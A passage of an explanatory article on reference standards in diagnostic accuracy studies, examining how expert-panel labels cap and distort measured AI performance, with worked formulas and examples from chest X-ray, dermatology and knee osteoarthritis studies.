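# Can AI be shown to outperform the expert panel that defines its reference standard?

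## What is a reference standard, and why do panels of experts set it?

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a test identifies people who have a particular disease, called the target condition. The test may be a blood assay, a scan, a doctor reading the scan, or software reading it. To score the test, researchers need a way to decide which patients have the disease. This is the reference standard, which most machine-learning papers call "ground truth". Sometimes a laboratory result or a biopsy can serve as the standard. Often nothing of that kind is available, so several clinicians look at each case, and the researchers treat the label they settle on as correct. This is a panel standard. It causes little trouble while the software is clearly worse than the clinicians, but it becomes a problem when somebody claims that the software is better, because the clinicians' own labels define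 the correct answers.

In 2018 the Radiological Society of North America ran a public contest for software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) described how they made the labels in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*. Eighteen radiologists first practised on the same 50 films. On one of them, most readers drew boxes around cloudy patches that they suspected were pneumonia and rated their suspicion medium or high, but two readers saw nothing suspicious.

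Three radiologists then read each of 4,527 films without seeing one another's marks, and the majority vote became the label. If there was no majority, or if one reader had boxed a patch that neither of the others had marked, a chest radiologist with more than ten years' experience reviewed all three readings and decided the label. This happened with 1,380 films, or 30%.

Suppose that on one of those films the senior radiologist sides with the two who saw nothing. The film is then labelled negative, and any program that flags the patch is counted as wrong. But the exercise did not establish whether the patient had pneumonia. The readers had no clinical history, side view or earlier films. They were told to mark patches that would suggest pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever.

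### Sensitivity, specificity and two kinds of accuracy

Take 100 films, with invented figures, and compare a program with a panel:

| | Panel: pneumonia | Panel: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Program: pneumonia** | 27 | 7 |
| **Program: no pneumonia** | 3 | 63 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that test positive, here 27 out of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that test negative, here 63 out of 70, also 90%. The program matches the panel on 90 films out of 100, so its apparent accuracy is 90%. Its true accuracy is how often it matches the patients' actual condition, whether or not anyone can observe that condition.

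Suppose that four of the seven patients in the top right cell did have pneumonia, that one of the three in the bottom left did not, and that the program and panel were right wherever they agreed. The program and the panel would then be equally accurate, each right about 95 patients. But the program scores only 90% in the table, while the panel would score 100% because it is marked against its own answers.

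Apparent accuracy can also be higher than true accuracy. When the program and the panel make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct answers. This can easily happen if the program learned from radiologists' reports.

Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, trained a network on about 700,000 chest X-rays labelled from radiologists' routine readings. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.985 on held-out X-rays labelled the same way. It fell to about 0.74 on 430 hospital patients with suspected pneumonia, whose diagnoses an expert panel had settled afterwards from CT scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness.

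Some of that drop is probably due to the patients rather than the labels, since around 60% of the hospital films were of bedridden people, who are hard to image well. Senior radiologists reading the same films were right only 71% to 76% of the time, about as often as the network, which suggests that a chest X-ray is a weak guide to who has pneumonia, whether a person or a network reads it.

### Why researchers turn to panels

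Panels usually set the reference standard because no decisive test exists. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used a panel. Psychiatric disorders, half of them dementia, made up 37%, followed by heart and lung disease. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* notes that fainting also has no independent reference standard, so a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist ruled on every case in which the earlier diagnoses and a year of follow-up did not agree.

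*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025), which sets out reporting standards for expert panels, also points out that many conditions show objective markers only in their late stages. Sometimes a decisive test exists, but researchers cannot reasonably give it to everyone. For example, they would not take a lung biopsy from a healthy volunteer to check an X-ray. Researchers can answer many questions by autopsy, but only for patients who have died, so a study that uses autopsies may still need a panel for living patients.

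Several clinicians on a panel also tend to interpret a test more accurately than one clinician alone, and they can weigh each result against everything else known about the patient, which a fixed rule for combining tests does badly. But Bertens and colleagues caution that the process is laborious and subjective, which may make its results harder to reproduce.

Panels differ in how much information they have, and this matters a great deal for claims about AI. Bertens and colleagues included only studies whose experts drew on several tests. In 80% of those that listed the panel's information, the panel had the patient's history or physical examination results. Such panels have more information than the test they are judging provides. In much imaging research, the panel sees only the image that the software analyzes. Its label is then a second opinion on that image, and there is no obvious reason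 why it must be better than the software's.

### How a panel settles on a label

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, updated the earlier review with 318 studies from 2012 to 2022, of which 31% tested software such as AI. The typical panel had three members. They sorted the procedures into four types:

- **Independent** (33% of studies): each expert judges alone, and a rule such as majority vote combines the verdicts.
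- **Consensus** (27%): the experts discuss every case.
- **Staged** (11%): the experts judge alone, then meet to discuss the cases on which they disagreed. Three radiologists worked roughly this way in *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia*.
- **Tiebreaker** (8%): the experts judge alone, and an outsider decides the cases on which they disagreed. The pneumonia contest came close to this.

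Staged and tiebreaker panels both use adjudication, in which experts re-examine the disputed cases and settle on a final label. In the remaining fifth of the studies, the reviewers could not tell what the panel had done. The earlier review found similar gaps. Of its studies, 83% left out a detail needed to repeat the procedure, and only 36% explained how the panel handled disagreements.

The choice of procedure affects the label. Members of a discussion influence one another, for better or worse. A vote doesn't record the margin, so a film that split the readers two to one gets the same label as a film on which all three agreed. Only 5% of the studies asked experts how sure they were. Some studies dropped the patients on whom the panel could not agree. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this because removing the hard cases inflates the accuracy of whatever is being tested.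 Dropping these patients also removes the cases where a program would have the most room to do better than the experts.

Researchers often report agreement between readers as Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, two readers of Kenyan children's chest X-rays agreed 96% of the time on whether an image was of adequate quality, but kappa was only 0.15. Nearly all the images were adequate, so chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement.

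A panel can agree closely and still be wrong. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, quote a definition of a reference standard as "the best available method" of establishing whether the target condition is present. Under that definition, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what qualifies. A reference standard can be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Researchers may use a weaker comparator, but Chen and colleagues propose that they then report agreement with it instead of "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity".

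This rule is sensible but permissive. If the profession accepts a panel, it counts as a reference standard, and agreement with it can be called "accuracy", however often the panel is wrong. The condition about proxies is stricter because it requires evidence that the panel's labels track patient outcomes. Few studies gather such evidence. Of the 81 studies in the 2013 review, ten checked their panel against another method, and four of those used clinical follow-up.

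### When the test helps to write the answer key

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test or reader being evaluated helps to set the reference standard. If panel members see an AI program's output before they vote, they may lean towards it, and the program then scores higher partly because the labels reflect its own output. A radiologist's score is raised in the same way when their own vote counts towards the label.

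Panels saw the result of the test under study in 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed. One argument for showing panels the result is that they will make more mistakes with less information. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, in which the panel records one diagnosis without the test result and another with it, so that readers can see how much the result changed the diagnosis. Only two of their 81 studies did this.

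Even careful studies can have this bias. The expert panel in the hospital pneumonia study saw the patients' CT scans. In one of the study's two groups of patients, radiologists reading CT were right 90% of the time, while the best result for anyone reading X-rays was 73%. In the other group, radiologists reading CT were right 79% of the time, against 76% for the better of two radiologists reading X-rays, a gap that chance could explain. CT is very likely the better test, but some of its lead in the first group may come from being part of the reference standard.

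### Three things "superhuman" can mean

A headline saying that an AI outperforms doctors can mean that the AI is more accurate than the average reader, the best reader, or the whole panel acting together. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). A program that is right 85% of the time would then be more accurate than any of the three but less accurate than their vote. Real radiologists tend to misread the same films, so voting usually improves accuracy by less than this, but it normally helps.

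Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, announced a network that detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They had four radiologists label 420 films and used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best radiologist's 0.442. They did not compare the network with the four radiologists as a group.

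Even the first of those results is uncertain. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) re-analysed the data and put the AUC at 0.77 for the network and 0.73 for the radiologists (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83). Because the data included four radiologists and only about 60 cases of pneumonia, the paper judged the evidence for a real difference "not compelling".

The CheXNet study also used an unusual scoring method, with no panel label. Each reader's score was the average of its F1 against each of the other four, so the radiologists were scored partly against CheXNet. This is a mild case of incorporation, and it raised the radiologists' scores. F1 between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as correct, so the published averages imply that the radiologists' average F1 against one another was only about 0.37, lower than CheXNet's average against them. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues proposed,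 this result should be described as agreement. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) interprets the low scores of both CheXNet and the radiologists as a sign of how ambiguous pneumonia is on an X-ray.

Later studies used one group of radiologists to set the reference standard and another to compare with the network. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) had three chest specialists set the label by majority vote, then compared a successor network, CheXNeXt, with nine other radiologists. The network did better than them on one of 14 findings, worse on three, and about the same on the other ten, including pneumonia. The researchers acknowledged that the specialists had no CT, laboratory or pathology results, and that the aim was to compare the network with individual non-specialists. *CheXpert*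 (2019) also compared its network with a kind of panel. Five radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote, and three others took the test both individually and as a voting group. This design still could not show whether the network outperformed the five who set the standard.

The first two claims can therefore be tested in the ordinary way, given enough readers and patients. The third claim, that a program matches patients' actual condition more often than the panel's joint label does, is harder to test when the study scores the program against that label. In the invented table above, the answer depends on the ten films where the program and the panel disagree, and the table doesn't show which was right about each.

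## Why can no model score above the panel that supplies the answers?

The panel scores 100% against its own labels, so a model can at best tie with it, and only by giving the same answer in every case, including those the panel got wrong. The gap between a model's score and 100% depends on how often the panel is wrong and whether the model is wrong about the same patients.

### The ceiling when errors are independent

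Take a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Let p be the panel's true accuracy and m the model's. The model matches the panel's label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If the two make their mistakes independently, both are right in a share pm of cases and both are wrong in a share (1 − p)(1 − m). So:

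apparent accuracy = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

Suppose the panel is right 90% of the time. A perfect model is never wrong, so the second term is zero and the model scores 90%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. One that is exactly as accurate as the panel scores 82%. A model that copies the panel's every error scores 100%, although its true accuracy is only 90%. (The formula doesn't cover the copier, whose errors are anything but independent.)

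Panel errors also shrink the measured gap between models. Under the formula, each extra point of true accuracy adds 2p − 1 points to the score, which is 0.8 of a point with this panel and 0.4 with a panel that is right 70% of the time. A better model still scores higher than a worse one as long as the panel is right more than half the time, but a study needs more cases to detect the difference.

Developers can estimate the ceiling their labels set if they have a better way to check a sample of them. *TamilEOT* (2026) did this outside medicine, for software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. A listener checked 197 clips. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where two sources of labels had agreed and 93.5% where they had not, for a weighted average of 97.1%. *TamilEOT* points out that a score much above 97.1% would mean agreeing with labelling errors.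 The best model scored 86%, well below that ceiling. The estimate is rough, since the listener heard each clip once and got three wrong.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare conditions

Statisticians worked out the equivalent formulas for sensitivity and specificity long before anyone tested neural networks on X-rays. Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, modelled a new test scored against an imperfect one and called the resulting figures "co-positivity" and "co-negativity". These are good names because the figures measure agreement with the reference test, not accuracy. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, rederived the formulas from patient counts and showed that the two versions match.

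Let d be the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have the condition. Write Seₚ and Spₚ for the panel's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seₘ and Spₘ for the model's. Then:

apparent sensitivity = [d·Seₚ·Seₘ + (1 − d)(1 − Spₚ)(1 − Spₘ)] ÷ [d·Seₚ + (1 − d)(1 − Spₚ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − d)·Spₚ·Spₘ + d(1 − Seₚ)(1 − Seₘ)] ÷ [(1 − d)·Spₚ + d(1 − Seₚ)]

The denominator of the first fraction is the share of patients the panel calls positive, and the numerator is the share that both the panel and the model call positive. The second fraction does the same for negatives. Both formulas assume that the panel and the model err independently among the sick and among the healthy.

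Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a condition, and the panel diagnoses it with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The panel finds 80 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones, which makes 125 positives. A perfect model would flag only the 80 sick people among those 125, so its apparent sensitivity would be 64%, and it would seem to miss more than a third of cases. The panel calls the other 875 people negative, but 20 of them are sick. The perfect model would flag those 20, so its apparent specificity would be 855 out of 875, or 97.7%.

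With the same panel and the same flawless model, the result changes a great deal with prevalence:

| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.1% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 13.9% | 99.8% | 94.9% |

The problem is worst for rare conditions, because healthy people then vastly outnumber sick ones and even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are true cases. At a prevalence of 1%, the panel would correctly flag 80 people out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495. The perfect model would disagree with the panel about all 495. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which rises in the table as the condition gets rarer.

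With a perfect reference standard, a test's sensitivity doesn't depend on how common the disease is. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) pointed out that with an imperfect standard, measured sensitivity also depends on prevalence. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that gold standards in practice misclassify a small number of patients. Those few errors can seriously distort a test's measured accuracy. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case of Valenstein's in which a test that truly detects 98% of cases appears to detect 67.1%.

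Rarity also lowers precision, the share of positive calls that the reference standard confirms. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, considered a reader who gives the majority's answer 90% of the time on a finding that the majority sees in 1% of cases. The majority would confirm only 8% of that reader's positive calls. A low precision or F1 score on a rare finding may therefore be a poor measure of the reader's ability.

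In principle, researchers who know the panel's sensitivity and specificity can run the formulas backwards to solve for the model's. Sherwin gives an invented study of 110 patients in which a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's true figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference standard instead has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, they are 85% and 100%. Sherwin's formula actually gives 101.5% for that last figure, which is impossible, so either the assumed error rates or the assumption of independence must be wrong for those data.

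A correction for the panel's mistakes is only as accurate as the researchers' knowledge of them. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a correction that uses the readers' kappa, for studies in which experts interpret both the new test and the reference test. But kappa can't detect a mistake that all the readers make.

### When the model shares the panel's mistakes

Hawkins and colleagues call independence "a highly questionable assumption in most cases", and it is especially doubtful for AI that reads images. If the panel and the program read the same blurred film, the blur can cause both to make errors.

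The formula for accuracy is easy to repair. Let w be the share of cases on which the panel and the model are both wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in a share (1 − p) + (1 − m) − 2w of cases. On all the rest they agree, so:

apparent accuracy = p + m − 1 + 2w

A perfect model has a w of zero and scores p, whatever one assumes about independence. An imperfect model can score above p, but only if the panel also made more than half of the model's mistakes. So if a panel is right 90% of the time and a model scores 96% against it, the two must share errors, and we can't tell from the score which is more accurate.

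Errors in the reference standard can greatly distort a classifier's measured accuracy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 80%, scored against a reference that was right 90% of the time. When their errors were independent, the classifier appeared to be 74% accurate. When the classifier was wrong wherever the reference was wrong, it appeared to be 90% accurate. At a prevalence of 10%, its true sensitivity was 80%, but its apparent sensitivity was 50% with independent errors and 94% with shared errors.

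Foody's correlation was as strong as the error rates allowed, but a moderate correlation can also inflate a test's apparent sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of all sick patients and never gives a false alarm. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if the two tests miss patients independently. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

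There is good evidence that experts and AI find the same cases hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of neural network to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images, where chance would have produced between zero and three. The researchers then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the label for 29.6% of the misclassified images and 66.2% of the others.

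This study is useful because most of its labels came from histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, rather than from people looking at the photographs. Of the 254 hard images whose labels the team could trace, 245 had been confirmed this way. Even these labels can be disputed, since pathologists agree only moderately about skin samples, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). The comparison also exaggerates the overlap somewhat, because it sets the images that were hardest for the networks against ones that all the networks got right. And with eight possible diagnoses, a dermatologist and a network can both be wrong about an image but give different answers. If the dermatologists had set the labels, the networks would have gained marks only where their wrong answers matched the dermatologists'.

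### How two models can change places

If errors are independent, the formula for accuracy shrinks the distance between two models but keeps them in the right order. Shared errors can reverse the order. Take 1,000 films and a panel that is wrong about 100 of them, with invented figures for two models:

| | Model's errors | Errors shared with the panel | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
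| **Model A** | 50 | 5 | 95% | 86% |
| **Model B** | 120 | 80 | 88% | 94% |

Model A loses 95 marks on films that it got right and the panel got wrong, and another 45 for its own mistakes. Model B makes more than twice as many mistakes as model A, but it loses marks for only 40 of them because the panel made the rest too. It loses another 20 marks on films that it got right and the panel got wrong. Someone choosing between the two models on their scores would pick model B, which is less accurate than both model A and the panel.

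Less overlap than this would still reverse the order. The worse model scores higher once its extra shared errors exceed half of the better model's true lead. Model A reads 70 more films correctly than model B, so model B would score higher with more than 35 extra shared errors, or more than 40 in total.

Researchers often use one language model to grade others, so this can be tested with real data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used one model's answers at a time as the key, then compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time,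 compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses, a task with trusted answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for a group of smaller, less accurate models. Two models with 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56 would agree on roughly 94% of cases. If one of them supplied the answer key, the other would score about 94%, while a flawless model would score 92%.

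### What the ceiling leaves open

The ceiling limits a model's score, not its ability. In the formula for accuracy, p and m are interchangeable. A study would find a score of 86% if the panel were right 90% of the time and the model 95%, or the other way round. Collecting more films would make the 86% more precise, but it wouldn't make either explanation more likely. So a score below 100% is no evidence that the panel is better, and by itself it can't show that the model is better either.

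A model can still beat individual readers who had no part in setting the labels, because the ceiling applies to them as well. If errors are independent, a radiologist who is right 80% of the time scores 74% against a panel that is right 90% of the time, while a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The model's true lead of 15 points shrinks to 12. That lead could disappear if the radiologist tends to misread the same films as the panel and the model doesn't.

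A model can agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another. Agreement among experts is therefore not a ceiling, though people sometimes confuse it with the one this section describes. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed this by simulating pairs of noisy labellers and training a simple model on their labels. The two labellers had an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 against them. The model scored higher because its predictions smoothed out each labeller's random errors, which the other labeller did not share.

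When a model beats individual readers, its advantage may come from cases on which the panel itself was divided. Elangovan and colleagues returned to the CheXpert X-rays and scored the three test-taking radiologists, along with several newer AI models, against the majority vote of the other five. Where the five were close to unanimous, the three radiologists matched the label 95% of the time. Where the five had split three to two, so that a single changed vote would have reversed the label, they matched it 63% of the time, not much better than guessing. On tubes and other support devices, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 for the near-unanimous cases, more than 20 points above the models'. For the split cases it fell to 0.72, below the models' F1, which stayed at about 0.76.

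## How much does the verdict change when a different panel sets the truth?

A study uses only one of the many panels it could have recruited, and another panel would label some cases differently. The formulas for apparent accuracy leave out this variation because they treat the panel's accuracy as a fixed number. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) measured how much two panels differed by giving them the same films.

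Nine radiologists, split into two groups, looked for six findings in 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. Three radiologists from each group read every film. They read alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in anonymous online comments. The two groups never conferred. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that allows for different readers on different films. An alpha of 0 means the labels are wholly unreliable, and 1 means perfect agreement.

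| Finding | Single readers | Majority votes | Any reader's "yes" counts | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy patches) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

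Majority voting improved agreement for every finding, but two majority votes still differed often about edema and nodules. (As with kappa, a low alpha can go with frequent agreement when a finding is rare. At an alpha of about 0.3, the answers still matched on more than 70% of films.)

Discussion helped a good deal with fractures, because readers who missed one had mostly overlooked it and usually accepted it once another radiologist pointed it out. Disagreements about edema and heart size are harder to settle this way, because readers can see the same thing and still apply different thresholds. For nodules, discussion made the two panels agree slightly less, since the second panel tended to hedge where the first said no. Within each panel, two rounds of discussion settled 88% of disagreements, yet on one film with a possible pneumothorax, the two panels reached opposite answers after discussion.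 Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same label.

After discussion, the second panel labeled 50 to 66 more films positive than the first panel did for each of edema, nodules and airspace opacity. A program that reproduced the second panel's labels exactly would have at least 50 false positives on each of those findings when scored against the first panel's labels. Nobody had CT scans to check which panel was closer to the truth.

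Even the same readers can produce different labels when their working conditions change. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) analyzed five readers who recorded whether they detected a cell nucleus at 1,144 places on breast-cancer slides, first unaided and later with an algorithm's suggestions on the screen. A separate program, whose answers stayed fixed, agreed with them 54.7% of the time under both conditions. But in 19.6% of the paired readings, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the program. The average stayed the same because there were almost as many switches toward agreement as away from it. The slides came from only five patients, and the unaided readings always came first, so practice may explain some of the switching. Olayinka also cites a 2026 study of breast pathology by Shamshoian and colleagues,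 in which a program's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the panel.

### The same students, two answer keys

A change of panel can also change a study's main conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student read the X-rays twice, 28 days apart, once with an AI program and once without, in random order. In the AI session, students gave their own answer first, then saw the program's answer, its confidence and a heat map, and could change their answer.

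The X-rays came from a public repository, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which listed 25 of the knees as healthy and 25 as arthritic. The researchers wanted an assistant that students would find believable but that made many mistakes, so they chose the images so that the program was right about 35 of the 50 by the repository's labels. By the same labels, the program's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002).

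A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the repository's labels or the program's answers, and met to resolve disagreements. They used the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). Grades of 2 and above count as osteoarthritis, while grade 1 is doubtful. None of the 50 knees was grade 1 in the repository, but the panel gave 23 of them that grade. It also moved five knees from healthy to arthritic and none the other way. On the 27 knees that the panel graded as either healthy or arthritic, accuracy was 78.4% without the program and 80.8% with it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.178).

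Baltay and colleagues also scored the answers in several other ways. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the odds of a correct answer were higher with the program's help.

| Answer key | Images scored | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | The 27 the panel could place | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | The 23 the panel could not place | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
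| New panel | The 27 it could place | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| New panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| New panel, doubtful knees counted as arthritic | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The odds ratio lost statistical significance under the new panel but changed little, falling from 1.23 to 1.16. The confidence interval around the second figure, 0.93 to 1.45, easily includes the first. A different test, which compared each student's two scores, still found a small benefit under the new panel (p = 0.037). Significance was also harder to reach with 27 images than with 50.

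The choice of labels made almost no difference for the 27 knees that the panel could classify. Most of the original benefit came from the other 23. On those, seeing the program's answer led students to change 116 answers to match the repository and 26 to contradict it. The program had learned from other X-rays with the same repository's labels, so it was passing on the repository's way of grading borderline knees. This helped the students if the repository was right about those knees, but if its labels there were close to arbitrary, the students only came to agree with it more, without becoming more accurate. The last two rows can't show which happened, because they treat the 23 knees as all healthy or all arthritic, when they are probably a mixture.

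There is also little reason to trust the new panel over the repository. Only one of its three members was a fully qualified radiologist. Before they met, their kappa was 0.181 on the five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes/no question, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. At the meeting, the panel gave different final grades to some images that had received identical sets of independent grades. It also graded more severely on average than the repository, so it may have had a lower threshold for disease. Baltay and colleagues therefore call it "a competing expert reference". Their study shows that the conclusion was unstable, but not which version was correct.

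### What dropping the contested cases removes

The study's main analysis under the new panel left out 46% of the images. Of the 27 that remained, 21 showed arthritic knees and six showed healthy ones. A student who answered "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, the same as the program and about the same as the students did unaided.

Dropping the doubtful knees also changed which mistakes the study could detect. The program made no errors on the six healthy knees, so whenever a student accepted a wrong answer from it, the student missed disease. When the researchers put the doubtful knees back and counted them as healthy, 247 of 354 such mistakes were false alarms. A clinic deciding which error to guard against would therefore focus on missed disease under the first analysis and on false alarms under the second.

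Researchers still drop uncertain cases. For *Ran Score* (2026), a method for grading AI-written radiology reports, six chest radiologists labelled 450 reports by majority vote. The researchers excluded findings marked as uncertain because, they reasoned, doctors would order more tests instead of committing to a diagnosis. That is often true, but a benchmark without uncertain findings can't measure how a program handles them.

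*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can judge how urgently a patient needs care, handles contested cases differently. It scores ordinary accuracy on cases where physicians broadly agreed. For the rest, it keeps the full spread of their judgments, which a majority vote would discard, and checks, for example, whether a model's answers are spread in the same way. This makes the physicians' disagreement the target, so a program that gave the right answer in every contested case would score worse for being too certain.

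### Reporting results by how far the panel agreed

Elangovan and colleagues recommend keeping the contested cases but reporting them separately. In their simple probability model, if three out of five radiologists see a finding, another radiologist has a 60% chance of siding with the majority. Over 100 such films, that radiologist can expect to score 60%, and the chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. Someone guessing at random can expect 50%. On films where 90% of radiologists agree, the radiologist can expect 90%, while the guesser can still expect only 50%. An expert's expected score is therefore not much higher than a guesser's on a test set full of contested films.

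They advise researchers to break results down by the panel's votes whenever even experts score poorly, which they define as below 80% for yes/no questions. Their own results for the CheXpert X-rays can be used to test this advice. The table shows how accurately Google's Gemini 3 and three radiologists detected an enlarged heart, scored against the majority vote of five other radiologists.

| Vote among the five | Films | Gemini 3 | Three radiologists (average) |
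|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 142 | 63% | 66% |
| 4 to 1 | 196 | 72% | 79% |
| 5 to 0 | 162 | 91% | 98% |
| All films | 500 | 75% | 81% |

Elangovan and colleagues use this finding as an example of a misleading overall score. Gemini's overall F1 was 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.68, but on the unanimous films it was 0.35 against their 0.70. Only about six of those 162 films showed an enlarged heart, so these F1 scores rest on very few cases. The gap in accuracy was seven points on the unanimous films and six overall, so by that measure the overall score was barely misleading. The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every heart normal would have scored 96% on the unanimous films.

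The results for support devices, mentioned earlier, are stronger evidence because 345 films had a unanimous vote and nearly half of those showed a device. Gemini 3's accuracy was 26 points below the radiologists' on the unanimous films, but only five points below on the 50 films with a three-to-two vote. A study that happened to contain mostly contested films would have missed a large difference in ability.

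Two models can also be ranked in the wrong order on contested films. On the hearts that split the panel three to two, the older Gemini 2.5 had a slightly higher F1 than Gemini 3 (0.69 against 0.67) but lower accuracy (56% against 63%). Gemini 2.5 labeled nearly every heart enlarged, and since about half of them were, a program that labeled every heart enlarged would have had an F1 of 0.67. The wrong order was therefore partly due to the choice of F1, and breaking results down by vote doesn't replace checking sensitivity and specificity.

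Five votes are also a crude measure of certainty. If 80% of all radiologists would report a finding on a given film, a random panel of five would split three to two about a quarter of the time. The usual panel of three can only be unanimous or split two to one.

A more basic limit of the breakdown by vote is that it can't identify a program that is better than the panel, though it can expose a weak one with a respectable average. In the coin-toss model, an expert is someone who tends to agree with other experts. Suppose the majority is right about 60% of the films on which the panel split three to two. A flawless program would then score 60% on those films, the same as an ordinary radiologist, and the ceiling still applies to the unanimous films.

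### What radiology managers found when they checked the labels

Labels can also fail to match what experts do at work. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months of 2019 observing the radiology department of a large US hospital. Its 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, were considering five AI tools. Developers had reported high accuracy for the tools, including an AUC of 0.93 for one that reads mammograms. When the managers tried the tools in their own department, all five disappointed them.

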